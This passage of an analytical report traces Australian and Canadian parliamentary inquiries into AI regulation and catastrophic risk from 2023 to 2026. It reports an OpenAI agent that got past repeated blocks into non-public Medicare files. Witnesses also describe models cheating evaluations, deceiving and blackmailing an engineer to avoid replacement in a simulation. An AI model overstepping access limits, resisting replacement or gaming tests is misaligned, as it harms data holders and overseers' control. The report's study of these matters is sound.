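The committee's two senators from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, dissented. In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds called an AI Act a "last resort" for gaps that changes to existing laws could not fill. They argued that such an Act would inevitably hurt private-sector productivity when growth was already close to stagnant, and they cited forecasts that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to A$115 billion a year to the economy. They also thought a list of high-risk uses would be redundant if the principles were good enough. Dropping the list would have removed recommendation 3, although well-written principles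 might still have covered general-purpose models.

McGrath and Reynolds said AI posed an "unprecedented" threat to cyber security and privacy, and worried that foreign actors would use Australians' personal data to target them with scams and phishing. They accused the government of doing "absolutely nothing" for two years. However, they proposed no measures themselves, and their reply to the 13 recommendations did not discuss frontier models, weapons or loss of control.

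### The government falls back on existing laws

The government had seemed to be moving towards new legislation. In January 2024 it conceded that existing laws did not sufficiently address the risks of AI, particularly high-risk uses and frontier models. It also promised to support international action on "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI". It published the guardrails paper eight months later.

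The emphasis changed with the government's National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025. Its three goals were to capture the opportunity of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. Under the safety goal, the plan provided for reviewing and adapting laws, setting up a safety institute and working with other countries.

The government's formal reply to the Senate came later still. It is dated March 2026 (Australian Government, 2026), but Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook* says it was tabled in April, about 17 months after the committee reported. Ministers grouped the recommendations by theme and didn't say which they accepted. On safety, they wrote that established laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, discrimination and workplace safety, would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI. They didn't mention the ten guardrails.

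The government defended this approach by arguing that Australia already had strong protections against many of the risks. Because the technology moved quickly, it would keep reviewing those laws and act where it found gaps. It also wanted Australian rules to fit with international ones, to reduce "regulatory friction" and support innovation. This position is defensible for a country that imports most of its frontier AI, but ministers did not explain why laws they had called insufficient in January 2024 were now a good enough foundation. A committee with a Labor chair had argued for an AI Act, but the Labor government ended up fairly close to the Coalition's dissent.

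The Australian AI Safety Institute was the main new measure. The government gave it A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year after that. Its job is to test frontier models, tell ministers and regulators what it learns, and work with similar bodies abroad, but it "will not be a regulator".

The institute was roughly what Sadler had asked for and Pocock had recommended. The government discussed it and Pocock's recommendation in the same part of its reply, but did not say that he or any witness had persuaded it. Microsoft had also wanted Australia to join the other countries with institutes, and the Bletchley commitments supported doing so. The testimony may have helped, but the published response doesn't show how much.

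In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Hunter Jay welcomed the institute but was unhappy with nearly all the rest of the government's response. He objected that the government had ignored the two most important categories of risk. One was misuse of highly capable models to engineer a disease or attack critical infrastructure, which he thought could pose a serious biological danger within several months. The other was loss of control, potentially in two to five years. He considered the institute's budget too small and wanted it to do technical research as well as evaluations.

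Jay was not entirely right about misuse. The government had written that AI would "almost certainly amplify and reshape" national security risks, and that the Department of Home Affairs was coordinating a group on synthetic biology and AI. It also had a general framework for managing crises. So officials had noticed the problem, though they mentioned these points only briefly in a long list and didn't explain what the group would do.

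Jay's complaint about loss of control is much stronger, because the government did not discuss the subject at all. He acknowledged that the government was responding to a report on *adopting* AI, but argued that a government responding to a report on adopting nuclear energy would be expected to discuss physical safety. The comparison works, though it doesn't establish how large the danger is. On that question, he mostly cited what the people running the leading AI companies expect.

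The government did use one employment forecast with a timescale. Ministers wrote that they did not expect the most significant effects on employment for at least a decade, citing the agency Jobs and Skills Australia. The agency had based this estimate on the capabilities of GPT-4, which was three years old by the time of the response. The response did not address whether the estimate would be shorter if it were based on a newer model.

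### The Medicare breach and the 2026 joint committee

On 20 August 2026, Parliament set up a new Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with members from both houses. The opposition proposed it, as Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) emphasise in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Its remit covered AI's effects on national security, productivity, competitiveness and living standards, and whether existing laws were adequate.

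It worked much faster than the Senate had. A petitioner on the campaign site GetUp complained that the public had only 16 working days to comment on 14 terms of reference, and suspected that the major parties had already decided the findings.

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance system. 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, citing Reuters, reports that the agent had been looking for figures on public medical spending. After being blocked repeatedly, it tried other routes until one worked. The site held aggregate statistics, and ministers said the agent had not reached anyone's individual records.

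OpenAI discovered this in August, while checking for incidents after its agents had hacked the technology company Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began with an apology at the committee's hearing in Sydney on 6 October, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to attend.

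The harm was small, and the incident falls well short of a loss of control. It resembled what the safety witnesses had described in one respect, because the agent got past barriers while pursuing an ordinary goal, without anyone intending it to break in. It also exposed a weakness in relying on existing laws, since a regulator can't enforce a privacy or computer-crime law against an intrusion that nobody has noticed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email.

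Much of the reported questioning was about that delay. Jo Briskey, the Labor chair, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and Kwon accepted that OpenAI should have contacted ministers directly. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he told the 12 members the company now monitored models in real time during tests and would support mandatory disclosure of incidents. He also said OpenAI was spending a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power on improving alignment, or how well its models do what people intend.

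Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Guardian the next day that it was disappointing committee members had not "lob[bed] a few harder questions" at Kwon. When Walsh gave evidence on 21 October, the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he hadn't supplied the questions beforehand, according to Brookes (2026) in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*.

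On 12 October, before its final report, the committee wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, with early recommendations. On 10 November the government announced mandatory safety and security requirements for frontier AI companies operating in Australia, which ministers said were in line with the letter. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that one senator was worried about political interference and that the government was accused of vetting the letter. If officials helped shape the advice, its match with the requirements is weaker evidence of the committee's influence.

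The government was also responding to an urgent review of the OpenAI breach, and it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It would consider six duties for AI companies, listed in UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays a Guardian report:

- keep safety controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- report incidents to the government promptly
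- allow independent evaluation of models
- publish a safety framework
- respond to changes in standards and rules.

A new regulator would enforce the requirements. The review also asked officials to consider making it a crime to develop a model that later causes harm, if the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

These proposals avoid the awkward fit in the Senate's recommendation 3, because the duties fall on frontier developers regardless of how their customers use the models. They are also far more demanding than anything in the March response. The breach probably explains most of the change, because the 2024 witnesses had already told the government much the same things about testing and oversight, and it had responded with an institute that had no power to compel anyone.

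The joint committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, followed in November with 46 recommendations. *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, describes proposals to embed evaluators in AI laboratories with "employee-like access" to their systems, set deadlines for reporting incidents, penalise rule-breaking and give the AI Safety Institute more money. Laboratories that train models overseas, as the largest ones do, might satisfy the same requirements through the international network of safety institutes. The committee also wanted a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. In early December 2026 these were still recommendations, and the government's own requirements were not yet law.

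## Canada's hearings on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, 2023 to 2024

Canadian MPs heard about catastrophic risk while they were studying a bill, so witnesses could ask them to change particular clauses. Attard-Frost (2025) recounts in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* that the government tabled its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022. ChatGPT came out five months later. AIDA was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and it never became law.

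### An AI act inside a privacy bill

AIDA was the third part of Bill C-27. Most of the rest of the bill would have replaced a nearly 25-year-old law on how companies handle personal information. According to the law firm Fasken (2025), AIDA would have covered AI systems used in commercial activities. It would not have regulated how police forces or government departments used AI.

The main duties applied to "high-impact" systems, which the original bill left the government to define later by regulation. MPs were therefore considering a law without knowing which systems it would cover. The bill defined harm as physical or psychological injury to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. This definition would cover a pandemic, which would harm many individuals, but it might not cover damage to an election, and several witnesses complained about this.

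François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, produced amendments to AIDA in late November 2023, two months after the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology had started its study. Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments* groups the changes under five headings, including obligations for general-purpose systems. The minister also named seven areas in which a system would count as high-impact. A member explained to witnesses before the committee that a company would have to assess the possible adverse effects of a general-purpose or high-impact system before selling it, and test whether its safeguards worked.

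These amendments would have given developers duties even if they did not know how customers would use their models. Australia's senators later got around the problem of unknown uses by calling general-purpose models a "high-risk use". But a company could still have trained a dangerous model and kept it on its own servers without triggering the new checks, and two witnesses asked the committee to close that gap.

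The amendments came before Jérémie Harris or Yoshua Bengio gave the evidence described below, so that evidence can't explain them. Bengio may still have influenced them through the government's advisory council on AI, which he co-chaired. Elissa Strome, who ran the national AI strategy and also sat on the council, told MPs that it had discussed the bill. Erica Ifill, a journalist who testified, complained that the public had no record of what the council's members had said. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Bengio persuaded the minister in private.

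### Jérémie Harris on weapons of mass destruction

Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, an AI safety company that works with researchers at the leading laboratories and trains American defence officials. On 5 December 2023, he told MPs that safety researchers privately spoke of near-future AI as a weapon of mass destruction, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #101 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He said laboratories expected AI to be able to carry out catastrophic malware attacks and support bioweapon design within a few years. He also said more advanced systems might become uncontrollable, for instance by stopping people from shutting them off.

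Harris also argued that the committee should look beyond existing models. AIDA would not come into force until 2026, and he expected developers to have scaled up their best systems hundreds or thousands of times by then, so a law written around the AI of 2023 would regulate obsolete systems.

Much of the witness's evidence was second-hand. He referred to published research on AI systems seeking power, but he based his warning about weapons largely on what he called "water cooler conversations", which MPs could not check. His company also earns money from officials' concern about the subject, which doesn't make him wrong but was a reason for the committee to ask for the studies he mentioned.

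Tech Newsday's *AI systems with WMD power will be here soon* (2023) reported the next day that such systems "could be only two years away". The headline is firmer than the testimony, because Harris had said only that risks on this scale were possible by 2026 ("absolutely on the table").

He asked for three amendments. The first would bar developers from training a model above a certain level of computing power unless they could prove it would lack certain dangerous capabilities. The second would make it illegal to publish a model that anyone could download and use to make such weapons. The third would apply the law during research and development, when a foreign state might steal a model or its developers might lose control of it.

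The first of these, a limit on training compute, led to the most technical argument of the hearing. Jean-François Gagné, founder of the Canadian company Element AI, pointed out that a developer could use more computing power after training to make a model perform as if it were ten times bigger. Developers could also specialise smaller models. The limit would miss both. Harris agreed that training compute was an imperfect measure but thought it the best one available. He wanted regulators to set the limit so that they could change it without going back to Parliament.

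Harris thought a compute threshold would also put the costs on companies that could bear them. His company estimated that the computing power to train GPT-4 had cost between $40 million and $150 million, and he said anyone with that much money could "afford a little auditing". Gagné was more worried that companies would respond to strict rules by keeping their models out of Canada, which is a small market. Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, replied that the Americans were moving in the same direction and were a big enough market to insist on compliance.

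### Bengio's evidence of 5 February 2024

Bengio appeared by video link two months later. He told members that he and many other leading researchers had brought forward their estimates of when machines would match people across a broad range of mental work (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 108*, 2024). People had previously thought this was decades or even centuries away. He now thought developers might build superhuman AI within 20 years, and "even possibly in the next few years".

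He spoke first of AI as smart as people and then of AI smarter than people, without saying how long he expected the step between them to take. He gave no odds for either date. Taken literally, his statement meant that superhuman AI was possible by 2044 and that he couldn't rule it out much sooner. He told the committee that the timeline was "very uncertain" and warned, "If we look at the low end, we're not ready."

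This wording was careful, but it left MPs without a number to weigh against the costs of a law, and nobody on the committee asked him for one.

Bengio told members that AI could do serious damage to society before it reached human level. When Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, asked what would happen without a law, Bengio listed threats in rough order, starting with disinformation, particularly deepfakes that could change people's political views. He expected a threat from AI-assisted cyberattacks perhaps a year or two later. He thought programming ability would improve faster than any other because developers could generate unlimited training data for it, as they had for the board game Go. He then mentioned that AI could help people make weapons, but gave no date.

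He said much less about loss of control. His list of dangerous capabilities included systems "finding ways to self-replicate in spite of contrary programming instructions", but he did not mention extinction. Members who thought rogue AI was science fiction could therefore still accept his case for a law if they worried about criminals and hostile states.

Bengio supported AIDA "broadly" and asked for several changes. The most important was a register, which would require companies to report to the government any system beyond a certain level of capability, along with their safety assessments and security measures. A regulator could use this information to set the conditions for later permits to develop and deploy such systems. Developers with billions to spend, rather than taxpayers, would have to show that their systems were safe.

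The duty to register would apply as soon as the law passed. Bengio proposed starting with the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The regulator could adjust it as the science changed. (The transcript says "operations per second", which is a slip, since the American figure counted all the operations used to train a model.) AIDA contained no such threshold.

He also wanted the law to list national security risks and threats to society among its high-impact categories, and to require developers to show that a system was safe before they finished training it. Later in the hearing, he said companies should also be prohibited from improving AI to the point where it could influence people better than a human could.

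Rick Perkins, a Conservative, worried that rules on general-purpose AI might catch harmless business software, and mentioned a company in his constituency that was teaching AI to tell scallops from surf clams. Under these requests, that company would have had nothing to register. Bengio replied that general-purpose systems were potentially the most dangerous if misused, and that overseeing them more closely would encourage developers to build specialised ones, which were usually what a business needed.

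Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois compared the proposal to drug approval, where the manufacturer has to show that a product is safe. Bengio agreed and said society already treated bridges, trains and new ways of processing meat this way. The comparison works for who has to provide the evidence, but less well for the evidence itself. Engineers know how to test a bridge, whereas Harris had told the same committee that nobody could predict what a larger model would be able to do.

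### The argument for an imperfect law now

Bengio's uncertainty led him to argue for legislating quickly. He told the committee that MPs would do better to pass "an imperfect law" that a regulator could adjust afterwards than to pass nothing or wait too long.

The reasoning is roughly that if superhuman AI is 20 years away, passing a law in 2024 instead of 2026 gains little and may do some damage, but if it is a few years away, a two-year delay could use up most of the time available. MPs can't know which is true. They can correct a clumsy rule afterwards but may not be able to reverse a catastrophe, so on this reasoning they should act before they are sure.

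This depends on the rule being easy to correct, and Perkins doubted that it would be. He said Parliament usually took five to ten years to revisit legislation. He also disliked giving officials "a blank cheque" to fill in the details without asking MPs again. Bengio, answering another member, said Parliament should stick to principles and let a regulator adapt quickly. That would make mistakes easier to fix, but it would also give officials more of the power Perkins didn't want them to have.

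Bengio himself raised a second difficulty. He estimated that under the government's approach, nobody would be able to enforce AIDA for about two years. Passing the bill quickly would only have started that wait sooner, so he wanted duties that applied immediately. Without them, his argument from short timelines does little to support the bill.

The argument is much stronger for the register than for AIDA as a whole. A register of very large models would be fairly cheap, affect few companies and be useful on any timeline, since the government would at least find out what those companies were building. But the possibility of superhuman AI in a few years is no reason to rush rules on hiring software. Parliament could have passed a short law creating the register and taken longer over everything else, but nobody suggested this on 5 December or 5 February.

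Most of the witnesses on those two days still wanted the bill to go ahead. Harris called it "significantly better than nothing", mainly because he thought the alternative was to reach 2025 or 2026 with no law. Quaid and her colleague Céline Castets-Renard also wanted to proceed, though neither relied on a forecast about AGI. Quaid argued that companies would follow their economic interests until legislators told them otherwise. According to openparliament.ca, Alexandre Shee, an AI company executive who testified that week, told MPs to pass the act with significant amendments on how companies collect and label data.

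### The witnesses who wanted to start again

On 14 February 2024, nine days after Bengio spoke, the Centre for Digital Rights called for "a complete restart". In a statement available on openparliament.ca, its witness asked MPs to remove AIDA from Bill C-27 and begin with a proper public consultation. He said that focusing on existential harms, which he called "unquantifiable, indeterminate and unidentifiable", meant "buying into industry's gaslighting". He argued that this focus drew attention away from mass surveillance, misinformation and damage to fair markets.

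His other reasons were that the government had drafted the act without consulting the public, and that the act focused too heavily on harm to individuals, although AI could discriminate against whole groups in housing, job advertisements and prison sentences. He also said the industry department had a conflict of interest, because it would regulate AI while spending public money to promote it. He pointed out that this money had gone to projects of people who championed the act, including Bengio.

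The objection about conflict of interest was a good one, and Bengio largely shared it. He had told the committee that the regulator should not sit under a single ministry, especially not one whose mission was economic growth.

The attack on existential risk is weaker. A danger can be hard to quantify and still be large, and Bengio was asking for binding duties on developers, which industry propaganda would be unlikely to do. The Centre for Digital Rights' witness also described large language models as unreliable, unpredictable and harder to explain as they get bigger. Harris had started from much the same observation, but the Centre's witness concluded that MPs should study the models for longer, while Harris thought MPs should stop companies from building the most powerful ones until somebody understood them better.

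Ifill had also asked for AIDA to become a separate bill. She was concerned about facial recognition that misidentifies Black and Asian people, and about police forces that train software on old crime data and then send more officers to neighbourhoods they already over-police. She also objected to the lack of consultation, because the people most likely to suffer from these systems had no say in the draft. The harms she raised were better documented than the catastrophic risk Harris described, which she did not dispute.

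Gagné, by contrast, thought the bill was too broad and vague, and that investors would go elsewhere if they couldn't work out what compliance would cost. He preferred precise rules for each industry. But he thought starting from scratch would take too long, so he advised the committee to keep working on the bill rather than pass it as it stood.

Gagné preferred to regulate each use, but Harris said that nobody could list everything people might do with a model like ChatGPT, and that regulating it one use at a time would be a "losing game of whac-a-mole". Harris wanted rules on the model for the most extreme risks and rules on uses for the rest. Good Ancestors had made the same argument to New South Wales two months earlier with its "second axis".

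Castets-Renard took a position between the two camps. She noted that other witnesses had discussed existential risks, then asked MPs to ban uses that were already unacceptable, such as widespread facial recognition. She also welcomed the separate treatment of general-purpose systems. Her evidence showed that the committee could address both present and future harms, although the argument over existential risk sometimes made it seem that members had to choose.

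### What members asked

At the two hearings where Harris and Bengio spoke, members took 23 turns asking questions about the bill. Only two of those turns included a direct question about whether people could control or survive far more powerful AI.

| Party | Turns | Main subjects | Turns on extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 7 | Scope of the bill, officials' competence, an independent commissioner, investment and patents | 1 |
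| Liberal | 7 | Urgency, flexible rules, checks before sale, benefits to the economy | 1 |
| Bloc Québécois | 5 | Deepfakes, consent, police use of facial recognition, Quebec's young companies | 0 |
| New Democratic | 4 | Voluntary codes, bias in training data, actors' copyright, delay | 0 |

A looser count would add Turnbull's question about the harms of having no law, one from the Conservative Bernard Généreux about terrorists and scammers, and one from the Liberal Viviane Lapointe about global security. That makes five, or just over a fifth. At least six turns were partly about investment, patents or the success of Canadian companies. Copyright and privacy each got little time, and the largest share went to the design of the law. These figures cover only two meetings, and the proportion across the whole study was probably lower, because much of the bill was about privacy.

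Two members told Harris that his evidence had sounded like a film. Généreux said he had felt like swearing, then expressed frustration that the government had put AI and privacy in the same bill. Turnbull asked how people could write rules for "something that is actually beyond our intelligence", when so much law assumes that somebody can foresee the consequences of an action. Harris suggested holding developers back until they could predict what a larger model would do, and requiring them to report safety test results once they passed a threshold of computing power. Turnbull then questioned whether computing power was a good guide to danger, in what was probably the most searching exchange on catastrophic risk at either hearing.

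Harris gave his own timeline when Brad Vis, a Conservative, asked him how AI might change cancer treatment at the hospital in Abbotsford over the next 20 years. Harris replied that people at the leading laboratories typically expected human-level AI in two to five years, or between late 2025 and late 2028. Vis then asked whether this was a bigger moment than the invention of the printing press, but did not ask how the laboratories had arrived at the figure.

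Vis was also the only member to respond to Bengio's timeframe. He said his daughter was one and would be 21 at the end of the 20 years, in a world he expected to be "crazy". He wondered whether MPs were fooling themselves in thinking they could do anything about it. Bengio conceded that no known method could guarantee safety, but said it would be foolish not to try to improve the odds. The chair then told Vis that his time was up.

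A Conservative asked one of the two direct questions and a Liberal asked the other, so interest in the subject didn't follow party lines. The parties were more clearly divided over what to do with the bill. Turnbull, for the government, twice suggested that MPs should not let the perfect be the enemy of the good, while Perkins said he never liked passing an imperfect bill, especially one this important.

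### How the bill ended

Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister on 6 January 2025, and the Governor General agreed to his request to prorogue Parliament until 24 March. This ended the session that day, according to the House of Commons' *INDU Committee Meeting* page. *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025), from the law firm Blakes, explains that prorogation kills every bill that has not passed and dissolves the committees. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the industry committee was still going through Bill C-27 clause by clause. The bill had not returned to the full House for its final vote there or reached the Senate.

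The immediate cause of Bill C-27's death was the prorogation of Parliament, which had nothing to do with AI. Prorogation also ended a cyber security bill, C-26, that had already completed third reading in the Senate, according to The Wire Report's *Four cyber bills dead as Parliament prorogued* (2025). But prorogation doesn't explain why C-27 was still in committee more than 20 months after the House had sent it there.

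Part of the explanation is that the committee was busy. On the day Harris appeared, it later questioned witnesses about a public fund for clean technology. After Bengio's panel left, members spent the last 20 minutes arguing over when to summon telecoms executives about mobile phone bills. The minister's amendments also arrived in the middle of the study, so the chair had to invite witnesses to revise the briefs they had already submitted.

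The bill's privacy half was large and came first, so a dispute over it could also delay AIDA. According to Mondaq's timeline, members had considered 11 amendments by one point in the clause-by-clause review: eight from the Conservatives, two from the government and one from the New Democrats. Constantine Karbaliotis, a privacy lawyer quoted in IAPP's *Bill C-27 awaits fate after Canada's prime minister resigns*, thought it too easy to blame Trudeau's resignation. He pointed to the delays in committee and said all the parties were responsible for updating privacy law. His comments don't establish which clauses held up the bill.

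Objections to AIDA also slowed the privacy bill that contained it, because the government's decision to combine the two subjects gave opponents of either a reason to delay both. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* reports that many people were surprised to find an AI act in a privacy bill, and that the lack of consultation became a serious complaint. In December 2023, Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc was ready to adopt the bill's first two parts fairly quickly, but asked whether MPs should stop and rewrite the third, AIDA.

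Catastrophic risk probably had little to do with the bill's failure. The Centre for Digital Rights objected to how people discussed it, but its main complaints were about consultation, conflicts of interest and harms that had already happened. No member at the December or February hearing opposed the bill because they found Bengio's or Harris's forecasts too speculative. The committee dissolved before it could report the bill back to the House, so it made no finding on either man's timeline and no decision on the register.

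## Canadian committee studies of AI risk since 2025

After the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025, the government did not introduce a similar bill in the next Parliament, so committees chose their own questions. The House of Commons ethics committee adopted a study of AI and its regulation on 17 September 2025, and the industry committee adopted one on AI in "strategic industries" on 22 September. On 2 October the Senate authorised its social affairs committee to examine the impact of AI in Canada. Three other committees were also holding hearings on AI in early 2026: the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research (12 February), the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights (23 February) and the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications (15 April).

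Because the committees were not considering a bill, they could also hear from people who mainly wanted an international agreement, which amending the failed act could not have achieved. However, the committees could use the evidence only to give advice.

### The ethics committee and superintelligence

The ethics committee usually deals with privacy, access to information and conflicts of interest. It studied superintelligence because Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois proposed the topic after a public warning from AI researchers that he said "blew me away". He called the warning the "Statement on Superintelligence", but the wording he recited came from the May 2023 statement on extinction.

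The first two witnesses appeared on 26 November 2025, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2025). One was Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long worked on the dangers of powerful AI. He defined superintelligence as AI smarter than the smartest people at every mental task. He said that if companies kept racing to build it with anything like today's methods, people would by default lose control, "likely resulting in human extinction".

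Bourgon began with how developers make these systems. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can understand each part. Modern AI systems come out of trial and error on an enormous scale, and their creators know little about what goes on inside them. As a result, the systems behave in ways nobody asked for. His examples were models that cheat on evaluations, show signs of attempted deception in their written reasoning, and increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. He called this concerning but not catastrophic, because the models were still limited.

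Thériault then read out a newspaper's account of an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, tried to blackmail an engineer after learning it was about to be replaced. He noted that it was a simulation. Bourgon said a model might do this without any training in self-preservation, because an AI pursuing almost any goal will do better if it stays switched on, gathers more resources and stops people from changing the goal. He said researchers had predicted this in theory ten years earlier and were now seeing it in tests.

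This explains why a capable system might resist its owners. It doesn't show that the system would win, or that the result would be extinction rather than a lesser disaster. Bourgon had little time to argue for those claims in five-minute rounds.

The only probability Bourgon gave MPs came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said "there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly". Bourgon took this to include extinction, so the figure also covers other bad outcomes. He said the companies expected to approach systems able to do all intellectual work in "some small number of years", though it could take ten if they were missing an important idea. No member asked for Bourgon's own estimate or how Amodei had arrived at 25%.

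The other witness, Antoine Guilmain, a technology lawyer at Gowling WLG, testified in a personal capacity. He warned MPs against assuming that newer, faster or heavier laws would be better. He said Canada already had privacy, copyright and liability laws that applied to AI, and that Parliament should look for gaps in them first. He also pointed out that the last version of the failed act contained 70 references to future regulations in 20 pages.

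Guilmain said he was concerned about superintelligence but could not define it. He doubted that MPs should "put a moratorium on a type of technology we're unable to define", and preferred to focus on existing systems in areas such as hiring, justice and biometrics. Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure had until recently contained rules on fax machines, and he expected a law on superintelligence to become just as outdated.

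Bourgon's definition is clear enough, but a ban based on it would be hard to enforce because nobody can check whether a system meets the definition until somebody has built the system. That may be why he talked about controlling the specialised chips and very large data centres that developers need, which inspectors could count. Guilmain's main example of excessive regulation, a small-town gym using AI to track its members' movements, is less relevant to the proposed ban because Bourgon wanted to leave chatbots, self-driving cars and drug discovery alone and stop only the race to build AI that exceeds people in every way.

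A member, Barrett, asked Bourgon whether the worst case called for a moratorium. Bourgon replied that one country or company slowing down would not stop the others. He wanted governments to build an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to agree on limits, verify them and enforce them. MIRI had drafted a model treaty. He asked much less of Canada. He wanted its leaders to say publicly that the race was too dangerous, and he wanted the House to call the heads of the AI companies to testify under oath.

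A member named Hardy asked the most sceptical questions. He sorted people into doomers, realists and enthusiasts, and put Bourgon among the doomers. He recalled that scientists had once said anyone travelling in a car at 100 km/h would die, and asked what was different this time. Bourgon conceded that many past warnings about technology had been wrong, but said the ones about nuclear weapons had been right. He thought AI was different in kind because it could automate the work of automation, which is a reason to expect large effects but not necessarily fatal ones.

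Members took 11 turns that day, and in three of them they asked directly about losing control of AI or preventing the worst case. At the hearings with Jérémie Harris and Bengio in the previous Parliament, members did so in two of 23 turns. Thériault took two of the three turns, which accounts for much of the increase. Other members asked about the cost of Europe's rules, product liability and whether Parliament should use AI itself.

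The committee resumed the study on 1 December 2025, according to its *Evidence* for that day, and kept inviting people known for warning about AI catastrophe. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, was the witness for the first hour on 26 January 2026 (*Evidence*, 2026). On 2 February, the committee heard from Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

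Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, appeared before the committee on 5 February. In November the chair, John Brassard, had complained that the clerk had approached the minister eight or nine times. Thériault suspected that Solomon's plan to focus less on regulating AI and more on its economic benefits was naive, and had wanted to ask him about it.

### Bengio and Sookman at the industry committee

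Bengio returned to the industry committee for its 29th meeting, held after the study began in September 2025 and before the 41st meeting on 1 June 2026. He appeared with specialists in privacy, copyright, cybersecurity and business. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #29 for Industry and Technology* lists "copyright" as the meeting's "winning word", so the discussion covered more than superintelligence.

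Kelly DeRidder, a Conservative, asked Bengio to distinguish superintelligent AI from the specialised systems that helped her constituents with brain injuries and medical diagnosis. Bengio said they were very different and often used different methods. He said society could have AI that cured diseases without building machines that were dangerous in themselves. But companies and countries were racing towards superintelligence, he said, because they believed it would give "superpowers" to whoever controlled it. DeRidder concluded that superintelligent AI was "the AI we should be cautious about". Bengio had drawn much the same distinction in 2024 to reassure a Conservative worried about software for sorting clams.

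He asked only that companies disclose how they manage risk and show that the systems they build will not cause harms that scientists can anticipate. He said California, New York and the European Union had all adopted similar rules, and that Europe's code of practice mostly covered what companies were already doing. The differences were that companies would have to publish reports and that a regulator could step in.

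Dominique O'Rourke, a Liberal, noticed a conflict in the evidence. Witnesses expected AI to displace workers within two to five years, yet some also wanted Parliament to take its time over legislation and wait for other countries. Bengio suggested starting with a few like-minded democracies instead of seeking agreement from more than 190 countries. On the pace, he said, "I think we need to go faster. I don't know how to do that". He cited the responses to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine as proof that governments could move quickly. But voters could see both of those emergencies for themselves, which made it much easier for governments to act.

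Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc asked whether the House should replace its scattered studies with one committee on AI. Bengio liked the idea but thought other committees should keep studying AI too, because malfunctions, disinformation and the effects on children needed different experts.

On 1 June 2026 the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology heard from Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, and two witnesses from the space industry (*Evidence*, 2026). Sookman said new AI laws would slow adoption because Canada is a small market and companies launch first where the rules are easy to meet. He said negotiations over AI contracts sometimes stopped altogether when the parties couldn't agree who would bear the risk of a law still being drafted. He didn't think Parliament should introduce a general AI bill while countries still disagreed about how to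 regulate AI.

He made an exception for "increasingly autonomous frontier systems that have the potential to create catastrophic risks" and for AI that controls critical infrastructure. He suggested borrowing from American state laws for these systems, since the companies already had to comply with those laws in their largest market.

Sookman had criticized the failed act, so his exception is a better sign of agreement than another warning from a safety researcher would have been. He and Bengio both wanted rules for the most dangerous systems and recommended copying ones that already existed elsewhere. They disagreed on how much else to regulate and how soon.

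A drawback of their shared argument is that if companies are already doing what a Canadian law would require, the law won't make them much safer straight away. It would mainly stop them from abandoning their precautions later and let a regulator intervene when those precautions fail. Ted Falk, the Conservative who questioned Sookman first, asked about the old bill and which countries to imitate, but did not ask what a catastrophic system might look like.

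### Bengio before the Senate

Geoffrey Hinton testified to the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology on 26 February 2026, two weeks before Bengio appeared on 12 March (*Evidence*, 2026). He warned senators that people might soon use AI to create "terrible new viruses", and that digital beings more intelligent than humans would pose a longer-term existential threat. "We have no idea whether we can stay in control," he said. He then spent most of his ten minutes explaining how language models work, comparing words to flexible LEGO blocks, because he suspected that many senators didn't know.

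At the March session, Senator Sharon Burey asked Bengio how long people had before superintelligence arrived, a question no MP had asked him in February 2024. He replied that nobody knew and that he was "kind of agnostic". He said some leaders of American companies thought it could take as little as a couple of years, which he considered "probably the short end", while others expected it to take closer to a decade.

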